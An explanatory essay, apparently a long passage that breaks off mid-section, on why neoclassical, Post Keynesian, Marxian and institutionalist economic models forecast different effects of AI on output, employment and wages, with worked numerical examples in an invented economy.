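# Why Rival Schools of Economics Forecast Different Effects of AI, and How to Use Their Forecasts Together

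## What an economic model takes for granted

Economists use models, which are simplified accounts of how an economy works, to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect production, employment, wages and profits. Economists from the neoclassical, Post Keynesian, Marxian and institutionalist schools base their models on different ideas of what drives an economy, most of which predate computers. As a result, they reach different conclusions about how much an economy will produce with AI and who will have work.

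Published forecasts differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. The bank Goldman Sachs expected a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjust. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites both figures and attributes the gap to disagreement about how capable AI will become and how quickly businesses will adopt it. But much of the disagreement remains even when people agree about the technology. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they hold different beliefs about how highly capable AI affects an economy. Cambridge Econometrics' *The right tool for the job?* reports that, in work for the European Commission, the same automation scenarios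 lowered output in one model and raised it in another.

In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. When the answers were weighted by each economist's confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed (Chicago Booth Review, *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, 2026).

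Two economists can agree on what a machine will be able to do and calculate correctly, yet one may forecast a boom and the other a slump. The difference can come from the assumptions built into their models before anyone enters a number about AI.

### Models, forecasts and scenarios

A driver with 120 kilometres to go who expects to average 60 kilometres an hour calculates that the trip will take two hours. This calculation is a model with one relationship and two numbers, and it leaves out roadworks, weather and stops. An economic model has more equations, such as one for how much of their income households spend, but it also works by leaving most things out.

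If the driver says "I will arrive at three", she has made a forecast, and she is wrong if she arrives at four. If she says "with the bridge shut, the trip takes three hours", she has given a scenario result. It states what follows from supposing the bridge is shut, though the bridge may well stay open. If she says "if they do shut the bridge, I expect to be an hour late", she has made a conditional forecast, which states what she believes would happen in that case. Karger and colleagues collected both conditional and unconditional forecasts to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy.

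Scenario results are not forecasts, though readers often take them for forecasts. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated that US output in 2030 would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher with AI than without it, depending on the scenario. They assign no probability to any scenario and state that the scenarios are not predictions. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, gives a similar warning about its own scenarios for skills and employment.

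Readers do not always heed such warnings. In February 2026 Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay set in 2028, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in which AI's success harms the economy. Its opening lines, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describe it as "a scenario, not a prediction". It still gripped Wall Street for a week, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities replied in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) and mocked the idea that anyone could infer future job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, though the essay had not claimed such certainty.

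### What the models measure

Output is the value of what an economy produces in a period, usually a year. To avoid counting the same thing twice, statisticians count only the value each firm adds. A baker who buys flour for 40 and sells the bread for 100 adds 60. The usual measure of a country's output is its gross domestic product (GDP). Whatever buyers pay for output becomes somebody's income, mostly as wages or profits, so total output equals total income.

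Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. In the national accounts it equals output every year, because statisticians count a firm's unsold goods as its investment in inventory. The equality therefore doesn't show whether firms produce because customers spend, or customers can spend because production gives them an income. Much of the disagreement between the schools is about whether spending or production comes first.

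The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. Korinek and colleagues put it at 60% in the United States today, and in their most extreme scenario it falls to 45% by 2030.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery gets 5% more bread from the same staff and ovens, its TFP has risen by 5%. If it replaces a baker with a machine and bakes as much as before, output per worker rises, but TFP rises by less, because the machine is an input too.

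Unemployment is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force consists of people who have work or are looking for it. Someone who stops looking is therefore no longer counted as unemployed. If 20 out of 100 workers lose their jobs, unemployment is 20% if they all keep looking for work and zero if they all stop. So economists who study AI also watch the participation rate, which is the labour force as a share of the adult population.

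### Closure

The driver meets a detour that makes the trip 150 kilometres long. If she keeps to 60 kilometres an hour, the trip takes two and a half hours. If she wants to arrive in two hours, she has to average 75 kilometres an hour. Distance equals speed multiplied by time in both cases, and she has to decide whether to hold speed or time fixed and let the other change.

Economists call this decision a closure. It determines which quantities in a model are fixed from outside and which adjust to make the accounts balance. A standard teaching example, from the Open University's *Macro Closure*, is a tax rise. If the model holds government spending fixed, the extra revenue shrinks the deficit, but if it holds the deficit fixed, the government spends the extra revenue. The predicted effect of the tax on the deficit therefore depends on the closure. In the model that accompanies the lesson,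 the user switches from one closure to the other by changing a single number.

The closure with the widest consequences concerns saving and investment. In an economy without foreign trade the two are equal by definition, since whatever people do not consume is either invested on purpose or added to stocks. The economist Amartya Sen noticed in 1963 that, given this equality, a simple model cannot be solved if the modeller also assumes that firms fix their investment in advance, every worker has a job, each wage equals what the last worker hired adds to output, and households save a set share of their income. The modeller has to drop one of these four conditions. Delpiazzo's *CGEs Closures* lists the resulting closures by the names still in use.

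A made-up example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose national income is 1,000, households save 20% of it, or 200, and firms invest the same amount. Households then decide to save 25%.

| Closure | Condition that gives way | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclassical | Firms fix their investment in advance | Investment rises to 250 and income stays at 1,000 |
| Keynesian | Every worker has a job | Income falls to 800, where saving at 25% comes to 200 again |
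| Kaldorian | Wages match what the last worker adds | Income moves from profits to wages; workers save less than owners do, so saving returns to 200 |
| Johansen | Households save a set part of their income | The saving rate drops back to 20% |

Depending on the model's assumptions, the same change in habits gives the economy more machines, makes it a fifth poorer, changes the division of income, or leaves it unchanged. Hartley-Ballestero (2021) makes a similar comparison across whole traditions of thought, writing Marxist, Keynesian and Walrasian (neoclassical) models in one mathematical form so that readers can see how each thinker closed the system.

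A model's omissions can also determine its results in advance. Korinek and colleagues write that their model "cannot generate the negative feedback in which disruption depresses demand". Unemployment rises in their scenarios because displaced workers need time to find new jobs. But however capable the AI is, the model cannot produce a slump in which the unemployed spend less and so put others out of work. The absence of such a slump from the results is therefore no evidence that one will not happen, and the researchers do not present it as evidence.

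### Paradigm commitments

A modeller can change a closure in an afternoon, but other assumptions are harder to change. Suppose a company's navigation apps all assume that drivers keep to the speed limit. When a driver arrives ten minutes early, the engineers conclude that traffic was lighter than they thought, so they correct the traffic data and keep the assumption about speed.

A paradigm commitment is an assumption that a school builds into all its models and does not give up when one forecast fails. Suppose a neoclassical economist forecasts that workers displaced by AI will find other jobs, and three years later many have not. The economist will probably look for whatever stopped wages from adjusting or made retraining slow. A Post Keynesian who forecast a slump that never came will look for the spending that prevented it, perhaps a government deficit or a boom in building data centres.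 Both learn something, but both keep the assumption they started with. This is partly excusable, because a forecast rests on many assumptions and economists can't tell from a miss alone which of them was wrong.

The schools are hard to compare because they not only disagree in their assumptions but also make assumptions about different subjects. *Making the Incommensurable Comparable*, by Dimmelmeier, Heussner and colleagues, develops a common set of categories and uses it to compare ten schools.

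*Conceptual differences between macro-econometric and CGE models* (Pollitt, Lewney and Mercure, 2019) compares the two kinds of large model that governments use most. In a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, prices adjust in many sectors until markets clear. A macroeconometric model uses equations estimated from past data and need not reach full employment. The paper, whose authors work mainly with macroeconometric models, traces most of the differences between the two to one assumption about knowledge.

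A standard CGE model contains people who know every opportunity open to them. Such people can choose the best one, buyers and sellers can find each other, and prices can move until nothing useful stands idle. Macroeconometric models of the Post Keynesian type start from what John Maynard Keynes called uncertainty: some future outcomes have not occurred to anyone, so nobody can list them all and give them probabilities that add up to one. Without such a list nobody can work out the best choice. People fall back on habit, modellers estimate the habits from past data, and resources may stay idle. Pollitt and colleagues put the result in two lines:

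- CGE model: demand = supply = potential supply
- Macroeconometric model: demand = supply ≤ potential supply

Potential supply is what the economy could produce if it used all its workers and machines. The sign in the second line allows for some of them to be idle, and the authors point to European firms, which typically run at around 80% of capacity. The two types of model give different results when one industry starts to invest heavily, as the AI industry has. In the CGE model, the money and the builders have to come from other industries, which then invest less. In the macroeconometric model, total investment rises because banks can create new loans and there is spare capacity. These are the textbook versions, and the authors note that some CGE models have since moved away from theirs.

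### The four schools

Neoclassical economics grew out of the work of William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Alfred Marshall in the late nineteenth century. It studies how people allocate scarce resources among competing uses. In its models, prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand, so in the long run the available labour, capital and technology determine output.

Post Keynesian economics stems from the work of Keynes and Michał Kalecki, and Joan Robinson and Nicholas Kaldor developed it further. Its central claim is that spending drives output and employment in the long run as well as the short, and that no automatic mechanism brings a market economy to full employment.

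Marxian economics goes back to Karl Marx, who published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867. It analyses capitalism as a conflict between the owners of the means of production and their workers. Marx held that profit comes from the labour workers perform beyond what their wages cover, so the replacement of workers by machines is especially important in the theory.

Institutionalist economics, which began in the United States around 1900 with Thorstein Veblen and John R. Commons, studies how laws, contracts, social norms and habits shape production and the distribution of income. Institutionalists hold that the effects of a new machine depend on who owns it, who may decide how to use it, and what the people who work with it can bargain for.

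New Keynesian economics is closer to neoclassical than to post-Keynesian economics. Stockhammer (2023) traces it to an earlier synthesis that fitted some of Keynes's ideas into neoclassical theory. Central banks use New Keynesian models, which predict the same long-run effects of automation as neoclassical ones but allow for a period of higher unemployment while the economy adjusts. Post-Keynesians accept some similarities between their school and this one in the short run, but reject any beyond that. *Post-Keynesian Economics* (Aboobaker, Köhler and colleagues, 2016) describes the New Keynesian approach as mainly neoclassical, with some market imperfections added. From here on, it counts as a neoclassical view with slower adjustment.

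### An invented economy

A small invented economy lets the reader follow each school's reasoning on the same numbers. Its labour share of 60% happens to match the American one, and its money amounts can be in any currency.

| At the start | |
|---|---|
| Workers, all employed | 100 |
| Yearly output | 100 |
| Yearly wages | 60 |
| Yearly profits | 40 |
| Machines and materials that firms own | 140 |

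An AI system then comes on the market. It costs 20 and lasts five years, or 4 a year. With it, 80 workers can make the output that used to take 100. Each worker earns 0.6 a year, so firms that let 20 people go would save 12 a year in wages. After paying for the system, they would be 8 a year better off at the old prices and wages, so they have good reason to buy it.

But those 20 workers used to spend their wages of 12 on what firms in this economy sell, and they may or may not find other work. The firms also have to compete with one another, and they have all bought the same system. After the economy adjusts, does it produce more than 100, or less? How many of the 100 workers have jobs? Do the firms, which bought the system to raise their profits, make more than 40 in profit?

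## The neoclassical view: displaced workers find other work and output rises

Neoclassical economists expect the 20 workers who lose their jobs in the invented economy to find other work, and output to rise as a result. A firm that cuts its costs with AI either lowers its prices or earns more profit. If it lowers its prices, its customers have more money to spend on other things, and the firms that sell those things need more staff. If it earns more profit, its owners spend the money or lend it to someone who will.

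Wages and interest rates help displaced workers find other work. When more people look for work than firms want to hire, wages fall, or rise more slowly than they would have, and firms hire for jobs that weren't worth paying for before. When households save more than firms want to invest, interest rates fall until firms borrow the extra savings. Economists use the term "compensation mechanism" for any process that replaces jobs lost to machines with jobs elsewhere.

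These adjustments take time, and neoclassical economists mostly make their claim about the long run. Once wages and prices have adjusted, everybody who wants a job at the going wage has one. Output then depends on labour, capital and technology. AI improves the technology without reducing the labour or capital available, so the economy can produce more. Karger and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that the standard models predict no lasting effect of rapid technological change on employment.

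In these models, workers also receive the gain in the long run. Korinek and colleagues explain that investors can always build more machines. If machines earned more than their usual return, investors would add more until the return fell back to its usual level, and the rest of the extra output would go to wages. Over a few years, investors can't build machines fast enough to do this, so the owners of capital keep part of the gain.

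### Running the invented economy

With the AI system, 80 workers produce the economy's previous output of 100, and the other 20 look for work. In a competitive labour market, firms hire until one more worker would add no more to output than the wage. At a wage of 0.6, the 20 workers therefore add about 0.6 each, or 12 together. Total output rises to 112. Replacing the AI system as it wears out takes 4 a year, which leaves 108.

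| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with jobs | 100 | 100 |
| Output, less the cost of the AI system | 100 | 108 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Profits | 40 | 48 |
| Labour share | 60% | 56% |

Firms now own capital of 160, counting the AI system, and their profits of 48 are a return of 30%, up from 28.6%. Investors will want to build more machines until the return falls back to 28.6%. At that rate, capital of 160 earns 45.7, which leaves 62.3 for wages, or 0.62 per worker instead of 0.60.

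This result depends on several conditions. People have to buy everything the 20 workers make in their new jobs. The money for the AI system has to come out of saving, which means that in the year firms buy it, either households consume less or firms invest less in something else. The 20 workers also have to be able to do the new jobs and find them quickly.

Their arrival must also leave the wage unchanged. Suppose each of them could add only 0.4 in a new job. Output would be 104, still higher than before. But the workers are all alike, so firms would have no reason to pay some more than others, and all 100 would earn 0.4. Everybody would have a job, but total wages would fall by a third to 40, and profits would rise to 64.

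### The task model

Economists who study automation mostly describe production as a set of tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses a version that Acemoglu developed with Pascual Restrepo. A law firm, for example, has to search old cases, draft letters and advise clients. Either people or machines can do a task, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Machines can completely replace people within a task, but doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another, because a faster search of old cases does little for a client who can't get advice.

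The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can make up for less of one task with more of another. At zero, firms need every task in fixed proportions. Below one, tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from the others. Acemoglu sets it at 0.5.

In this model, AI can take over tasks from people, which is automation in the narrow sense. It can also help people with the tasks they keep, make machines better at tasks they already do, or create new tasks for people.

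When AI takes over a task, it affects wages in two opposite ways. The workers who did the task crowd into the remaining ones, where each additional worker adds less value. Acemoglu calls this the displacement effect. But AI also makes production cheaper, and the richer economy needs more of every task, including those that people still do, which is the productivity effect. Wages rise if the productivity effect is larger.

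A machine that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces is therefore the worst kind for workers. If the AI system in the invented economy cost 11 a year instead of 4, firms would still buy it, because it would save them 12 in wages. It would displace the same 20 people, but output would be only 101 once they had found new work.

New tasks always raise both wages and the labour share in this model. Tools that help people work faster do less for wages than one might expect. If clerks can draft twice as many letters but clients want few more, the price of a letter falls by more than half. With an elasticity of 0.5 and about 40% of income going to capital, Acemoglu finds that such tools barely raise wages.

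### How much AI adds to productivity

To get from tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a result known as Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. It gives a short rule for the gain in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks × average proportional cost saving in those tasks

The rule works because a competitive economy already uses each worker and machine where it adds the most. Moving a few changes output very little, so almost all of the gain comes from the resources the new technology saves. In the invented economy, the 20 workers' tasks cost 12, or 12% of the initial output of 100. The AI system does them for 4, a saving of two-thirds. Two-thirds of 12% is 8%, which matches the rise in output from 100 to 108.

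Acemoglu's estimate for the United States over ten years runs as follows.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of work, by wages, that AI could affect | 20% |
| Part of that work where using AI would pay within ten years | 23% |
| Share of GDP affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs in the affected tasks | 27% |
| Labour's share of costs in the affected industries | 53.5% |
| Saving on all costs (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
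| TFP gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

Spread over ten years, this is a little under 0.07 percentage points a year. Many people still quote a total of 0.71%, which comes from an April 2024 draft, but the version published in the journal *Economic Policy* has 0.66%. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reproduces the draft's abstract.

Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments behind the 27% involved tasks that AI learns easily. These tasks have a clear measure of success, as when resetting a customer's password. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is much harder to learn from data. He assumes that AI saves only 7% of labour costs in the hard tasks, which lowers the total to 0.53%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more, and he estimates a rise of 0.9% to about 1.6% over the decade. He warns that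 some of this rise could come from things that make people worse off, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks.

The rule is sound for small changes, but several of the inputs are weak. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and Acemoglu applies it to all AI because he has no better estimate. The 27% averages two early experiments. In one, people used ChatGPT-3.5 for writing tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes. AI has improved a lot since then. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports an OpenAI test on professional tasks that take seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time.

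A good test result isn't enough to predict how many firms will use the system or how much they will save. But if AI were profitable to use in all of that 20% of work, and saved twice as much, the rule would give a gain of 5.8% over ten years. That is almost nine times Acemoglu's figure, but still less than 0.6 percentage points a year.

### How the task model reaches growth of 18% a year

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a similar task model, with the same elasticity of 0.5, and get growth of 18% a year. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can handle harder tasks every year. If there is a hardest human task, machines eventually reach it and can do everything, but otherwise some work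 is always left for people.

In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise nearly as fast. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years or after five, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Once machines can do every task, output grows by 18% a year.

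The 18% follows from a few numbers that Korinek and Suh chose. After full automation, output depends almost entirely on the stock of machines. Machines worth 100 produce output worth 50 a year and lose 10 of their value to wear. The formula for household saving implies that people invest 56% of output, or 28. The stock at the end of the year is therefore 100 − 10 + 28 = 118, which produces 18% more the next year.

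People save this much in the model because machines have become a much better investment. Machines worth 100 earn 50 a year after full automation, up from about 16 at the start. If households saved only 30% of output, the same calculation would give growth of 5%. The forecast therefore depends on assumptions about saving as well as about machines.

### Why wages can collapse

Wages fall in both scenarios with full automation, even though output takes off. Suppose that people do every task at first, and count their output and their wage as 1. Machines then learn to do some of the tasks, and there are as many machines as anyone could use. With an elasticity of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's formulas give these ceilings:

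| Share of tasks machines can do | Highest output | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 |

When machines can do half of the tasks, output can only quadruple, however many machines there are, because the other half still needs people. Economists call this limit a bottleneck, and it is tighter when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, machines that can do 90% of the tasks could raise output at most 18-fold, instead of 100-fold.

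While human labor is the bottleneck, wages are high because nobody can build more of it. Once machines can do every task, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn. With the starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5.

The number of machines will be limited, so wages can fall before full automation. Suppose there are four machines for every worker, and a machine does as much of a task as a person does. As long as machines can do less than 80% of the tasks, people are scarcer than machines and earn more. Beyond 80%, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do, so people do some of those tasks too and earn the same as a machine. If investors build more machines, people become scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the building of capital. In their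 fourth scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but never all of them. Wages collapse at first and start to grow again after about nine years.

The same thing can happen in the invented economy. The AI system does the work of 20 people for 4 a year, or 0.2 for each person it replaces. If it could do every job at that price, the wage would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. All 100 workers would still have jobs, because firms would rather hire people at any wage below 0.2.

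### What GATE adds

Acemoglu, and Korinek and Suh, take AI progress as given. In *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI models that progress as the result of investment. Investment buys chips and research into better hardware and software, which let developers train more capable AI and run more copies of it. AI then takes over more tasks and output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

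Growth speeds up long before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. Output can grow this fast while people still do the other 70% because the limit set by those tasks is not reached immediately. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks can raise output to at most about twice its starting level, and an economy growing by 20% a year takes almost four years to double. By then AI can do more tasks, so the limit is higher.

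Potlogea and Ho also tried to slow growth in the model. They let investors doubt how far AI would advance, gave them only part of the benefits of research, and stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, output still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

The model is a poor guide to dates. With its standard settings it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large, but investors may have been too cautious or may have known of obstacles that the model omits. One thing GATE omits is the need for robots to do physical work, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges.

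### One school, very different forecasts

The annual gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures is about 250-fold, because Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years and Korinek's 18% is growth in a single year. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, calls the gap 25-fold, which ignores this difference in time periods.

| | Tasks that AI takes over | Elasticity | Result |
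|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks worth 4.6% of GDP in ten years | 0.5 | TFP up 0.66% in ten years |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | 0.5 | Growth of 2% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 20 years | All tasks | 0.5 | Growth of 18% a year in the end |
| GATE, standard settings | 30% of tasks, and rising | 0.6 | Growth above 20% a year |

Most of the range in forecasts comes from the share of tasks that AI takes over and from whether the modeller assumes investors can build AI workers as fast as they can afford them. The elasticities hardly differ. Korinek and colleagues produce their three scenarios for 2030 with a single model by changing how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much money it saves and how easily workers change jobs.

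Research could widen the range further. If AI does the work of scientists, it can find ideas that raise output everywhere, and the extra output pays for more AI scientists. Korinek and Suh show that with enough automation, this loop makes output grow without limit in a finite time. That is impossible in a real economy, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The only research GATE includes is on chips and software. Korinek and colleagues include all research and still find that it adds less than 1% to output per worker by 2030, because much research requires physical work that AI can't do. Acemoglu leaves out a revolution in science because in 2024 he thought one unlikely within ten years.

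Economists usually call growth above 30% a year explosive. In theory, AI could cause it by removing the shortage of workers. Factories can double their machines in a few years, but the number of workers takes decades to double, so there are too few people to use the machines. If AI can do the work, firms can add AI workers as they add machines. According to Karger and colleagues, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half if AI can broadly replace human labour.

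Limited land, minerals and energy might stop explosive growth. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce to their model, and assume it earns a tenth of income, growth eventually ends. Wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even though people always have some tasks left to do. Most economists don't expect explosive growth anyway. Those whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of about 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

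These models all keep the neoclassical assumptions, including that people buy whatever the economy produces. Their forecasts differ because the researchers disagree about what AI will be able to do, how quickly firms will adopt it and what people will do with the income. New evidence on those questions could bring the forecasts together.

### Full employment as an assumption

Critics from other schools object that neoclassical models assume full employment, so their results can't be evidence for it. Acemoglu takes the number of workers as given and defines equilibrium as a state in which they all have work, so no choice of numbers in his model can produce unemployment. In Korinek and Suh's model, the household supplies all its labour at whatever wage it can get. In GATE, one imaginary planner assigns workers to tasks and decides how to use everything the economy makes, so nothing goes unsold.

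Korinek and colleagues do allow for unemployment, and in their extreme scenario nearly one in five office and professional workers is out of work by 2030. But other jobs are available, and wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher than they would have been without AI.

Neoclassical economists reply that they assume full employment in the long run because that is what has happened. For two centuries machines have taken over work in fields, workshops and offices. If no new work had replaced it, most people would be unemployed by now. Tawil reports that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. On this view, a forecaster who expects lasting unemployment has to explain why AI would differ from every earlier machine.

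The record is strong evidence that economies as a whole find new uses for labour, but weaker evidence about the people whom machines replace. When mechanical looms spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply, and thousands of weavers lost their living. Tawil also describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but the shop needs fewer people, so replacement jobs have to appear elsewhere.

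It is also unclear what kept people in work. Wages and prices may have adjusted as the theory describes, or spending may have grown for other reasons. Some mainstream economists have built models in which spending falls short. Acemoglu attributes much of this employment to new tasks, and doubts that AI companies are trying to create them. He and Simon Johnson have argued that powerful people decide which technologies get built.

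Korinek and Suh raise a further doubt from within the school, suggesting that wages held up over the past two centuries because machines could do only some tasks, which kept workers scarce. If AI ends that scarcity, everyone in their model still has a job, but only because they assume people will work at any wage. Real people might stop looking for work if it paid a third of what it used to. The unemployment rate excludes people who aren't looking, so it could then stay low while many had no job.

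## The Post Keynesian view: output depends on spending

In the neoclassical run of the invented economy, the 20 displaced workers found new jobs and somebody bought everything they made. Post Keynesian economists don't assume those buyers will exist. Firms hire people when they expect to sell what those people produce, and the displaced workers have just lost the wages of 12 that they used to spend. Unless someone else spends more, firms sell less and lay off more workers, including some whose work AI can't do.

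Many economists accept this reasoning for a recession, but Post Keynesians also apply it to the long run. *Kaleckian economics after Kalecki* (Hein, 2025) surveys the branch of the school that follows Michał Kalecki. In his theory, a capitalist economy usually has idle machines and people who want work but can't find it.

### Why spending can fall short

A café with empty tables could serve more lunches with the staff it has. Hiring another waiter at a lower wage would not bring in more customers. Post Keynesians think most firms are in this position most of the time.

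Post Keynesians doubt that falling interest rates turn extra saving into investment, because firms can't know what savers will buy later. If a household saves 100 by not eating out, the restaurant loses 100 in sales at once. The household doesn't order anything for later, and may not know what it will want. The owner sees only the lost sales, which are a reason to invest less. Firms would know what to build if people could order today everything they will buy in the next 20 years, but people don't know what will be on sale or whether they will have a job.

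Investment doesn't have to wait for savings either. A bank creates new money when it makes a loan. If a firm borrows 100 to buy a machine, the people who make the machine receive 100 in income, and whatever nobody spends on consumption becomes somebody's savings. In this account, investment determines saving. The central bank sets the short-term interest rate, so the rate doesn't move by itself to match saving with investment.

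### Where profits come from

Kalecki worked out what this implies for profits. In an economy without a government or foreign trade, all income is wages or profits, and all spending is consumption or investment:

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

If workers spend all their wages, wages and workers' consumption cancel out:

profits = owners' consumption + investment

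So far this is accounting, and a neoclassical economist could accept it. Kalecki's theory adds that spending by owners and firms determines profits, rather than the reverse, because owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn, which depends on their customers. In an economy with a government and foreign trade, a budget deficit and an export surplus also add to profits.

The same equation gives total output. Blecker (2024), in *Monopoly, Inequality, and the Economy*, derives it for students. If profits are a fixed share of output, output has to be large enough for that share to equal what owners and firms spend:

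output = (owners' consumption + investment) ÷ profit share

In the invented economy, owners and firms spend 40 and the profit share is 40%, so output is 100.

### Running the invented economy again

With the AI system, 80 workers paid 0.6 each can make 100 units, so the labour cost per unit falls from 0.60 to 0.48. Suppose that prices and wages stay the same and that owners and firms still spend 40, plus 4 a year on the AI system.

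If firms kept producing 100, they would pay wages of 48. Total spending would be 48 + 44 = 92, and goods worth 8 would go unsold. So firms cut production by 8, which costs workers 3.8 in wages, and sales fall again by that amount. Each cut in production is about half the size of the one before. Together the cuts reduce output by 15.4, to 44 ÷ 0.52 = 84.6, which takes 67.7 workers to produce.

| | Before | After |
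|---|---|---|
| Workers with jobs | 100 | 67.7 |
| Output | 100 | 84.6 |
| Output, less the cost of the AI system | 100 | 80.6 |
| Wages | 60 | 40.6 |
| Profits | 40 | 44 |
| Profits, less the cost of the AI system | 40 | 40 |

The AI system can do the work of 20 people, but 32 lose their jobs. Profits rise from 40 to 44, but the extra 4 only covers the cost of the system. Each firm expected to gain by cutting wages, but workers had been spending those wages on other firms' products.

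To employ all 100 workers, the economy would have to produce 125. Wages would be 60, so owners and firms would have to spend 65 instead of 44. In the Post Keynesian view, no automatic process adds the missing 21 of spending.

The timing of the spending also matters. If firms paid the full 20 for the system in the first year, owners and firms would spend 60 that year, output would be 115, and 92 people would have jobs. In each of the next four years they would spend only 40, so output would fall to 77 and employment to 62. A boom in building AI can therefore temporarily hide the job losses that using it will cause.

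A more expensive machine also has the opposite effect from the neoclassical run, where a system costing 11 a year instead of 4 left the economy with almost no gain. Here the higher cost means more spending, so output falls only to 98 and 78 people keep their jobs.

### When higher wages raise output

Suppose the workers who still have jobs win a raise from 0.6 to 0.75. Labour cost per unit returns to 0.60, output rises to 44 ÷ 0.40 = 110, and 88 people have work. Profits are still 44, because owners and firms spend the same as before. In Blecker's fuller model, firms also invest more when sales rise, so higher wages increase total profits. No firm would gain by raising wages alone, since its workers spend most of their pay elsewhere.

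Economists call demand wage-led if output rises when income moves from profits to wages, and profit-led if it falls. The invented economy is wage-led because of how it is set up, since workers spend everything and investment doesn't depend on profits. In a real economy, workers save a little, and higher profits may encourage firms to invest and help them pay for it. Blecker shows that, without foreign trade, demand is wage-led if

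workers' extra consumption per extra 1 of wages > owners' extra consumption + firms' extra investment per extra 1 of profits

Suppose workers spend 90 of every extra 100 they earn, while an extra 100 of profits leads owners to consume 40 more and firms to invest 30 more. Moving 100 from profits to wages then raises spending by 20. If firms would instead invest 60 more, the same move lowers spending by 10. In that case, the fall in the labour share that AI causes would support demand. Foreign trade also makes a profit-led result more likely, because higher wages can make exports more expensive.

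Researchers who estimate the effects on consumption, investment and trade separately and add them up mostly find wage-led demand, except in some small, very open economies and in countries that export raw materials. Those who estimate the total effect directly tend to find profit-led demand, often in the United States. Hein, who works in the Kaleckian tradition, thinks the direct studies pick up short-run swings. In an upturn, firms spread the salaries of their permanent staff over more sales, so the profit share rises because output has risen. That is plausible, but it leaves open how strongly firms would invest in response to higher profits from AI.

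### The long run

Over many years, investment depends on sales, because a firm that sells less needs fewer machines. The calculations so far leave this out by treating investment as a given amount. Serrano (1995), in the Cambridge dissertation *The Sraffian Supermultiplier*, examines when an economy's productive capacity depends on demand and when it depends on resources.

In Serrano's model, investment follows output. Growth comes from autonomous spending, which doesn't depend on current income and doesn't add to capacity, such as exports, government purchases, and consumption paid for with credit or savings. If workers spend their wages, then

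output = autonomous spending ÷ (1 − wage share − investment share)

An ordinary multiplier counts only the extra consumption that spending causes. This one counts the extra investment too, which makes it a supermultiplier.

Suppose that half of the 40 in the invented economy is autonomous consumption by owners and the other half is investment, equal to 20% of output. Output is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.60 − 0.20) = 100, as before. With AI, the wage share falls to 0.48 and investment takes 24% of output, including the cost of the system. Output falls to 20 ÷ 0.28 = 71, and 57 people have jobs. Output is lower than 84.6 because firms that sell less also invest less.

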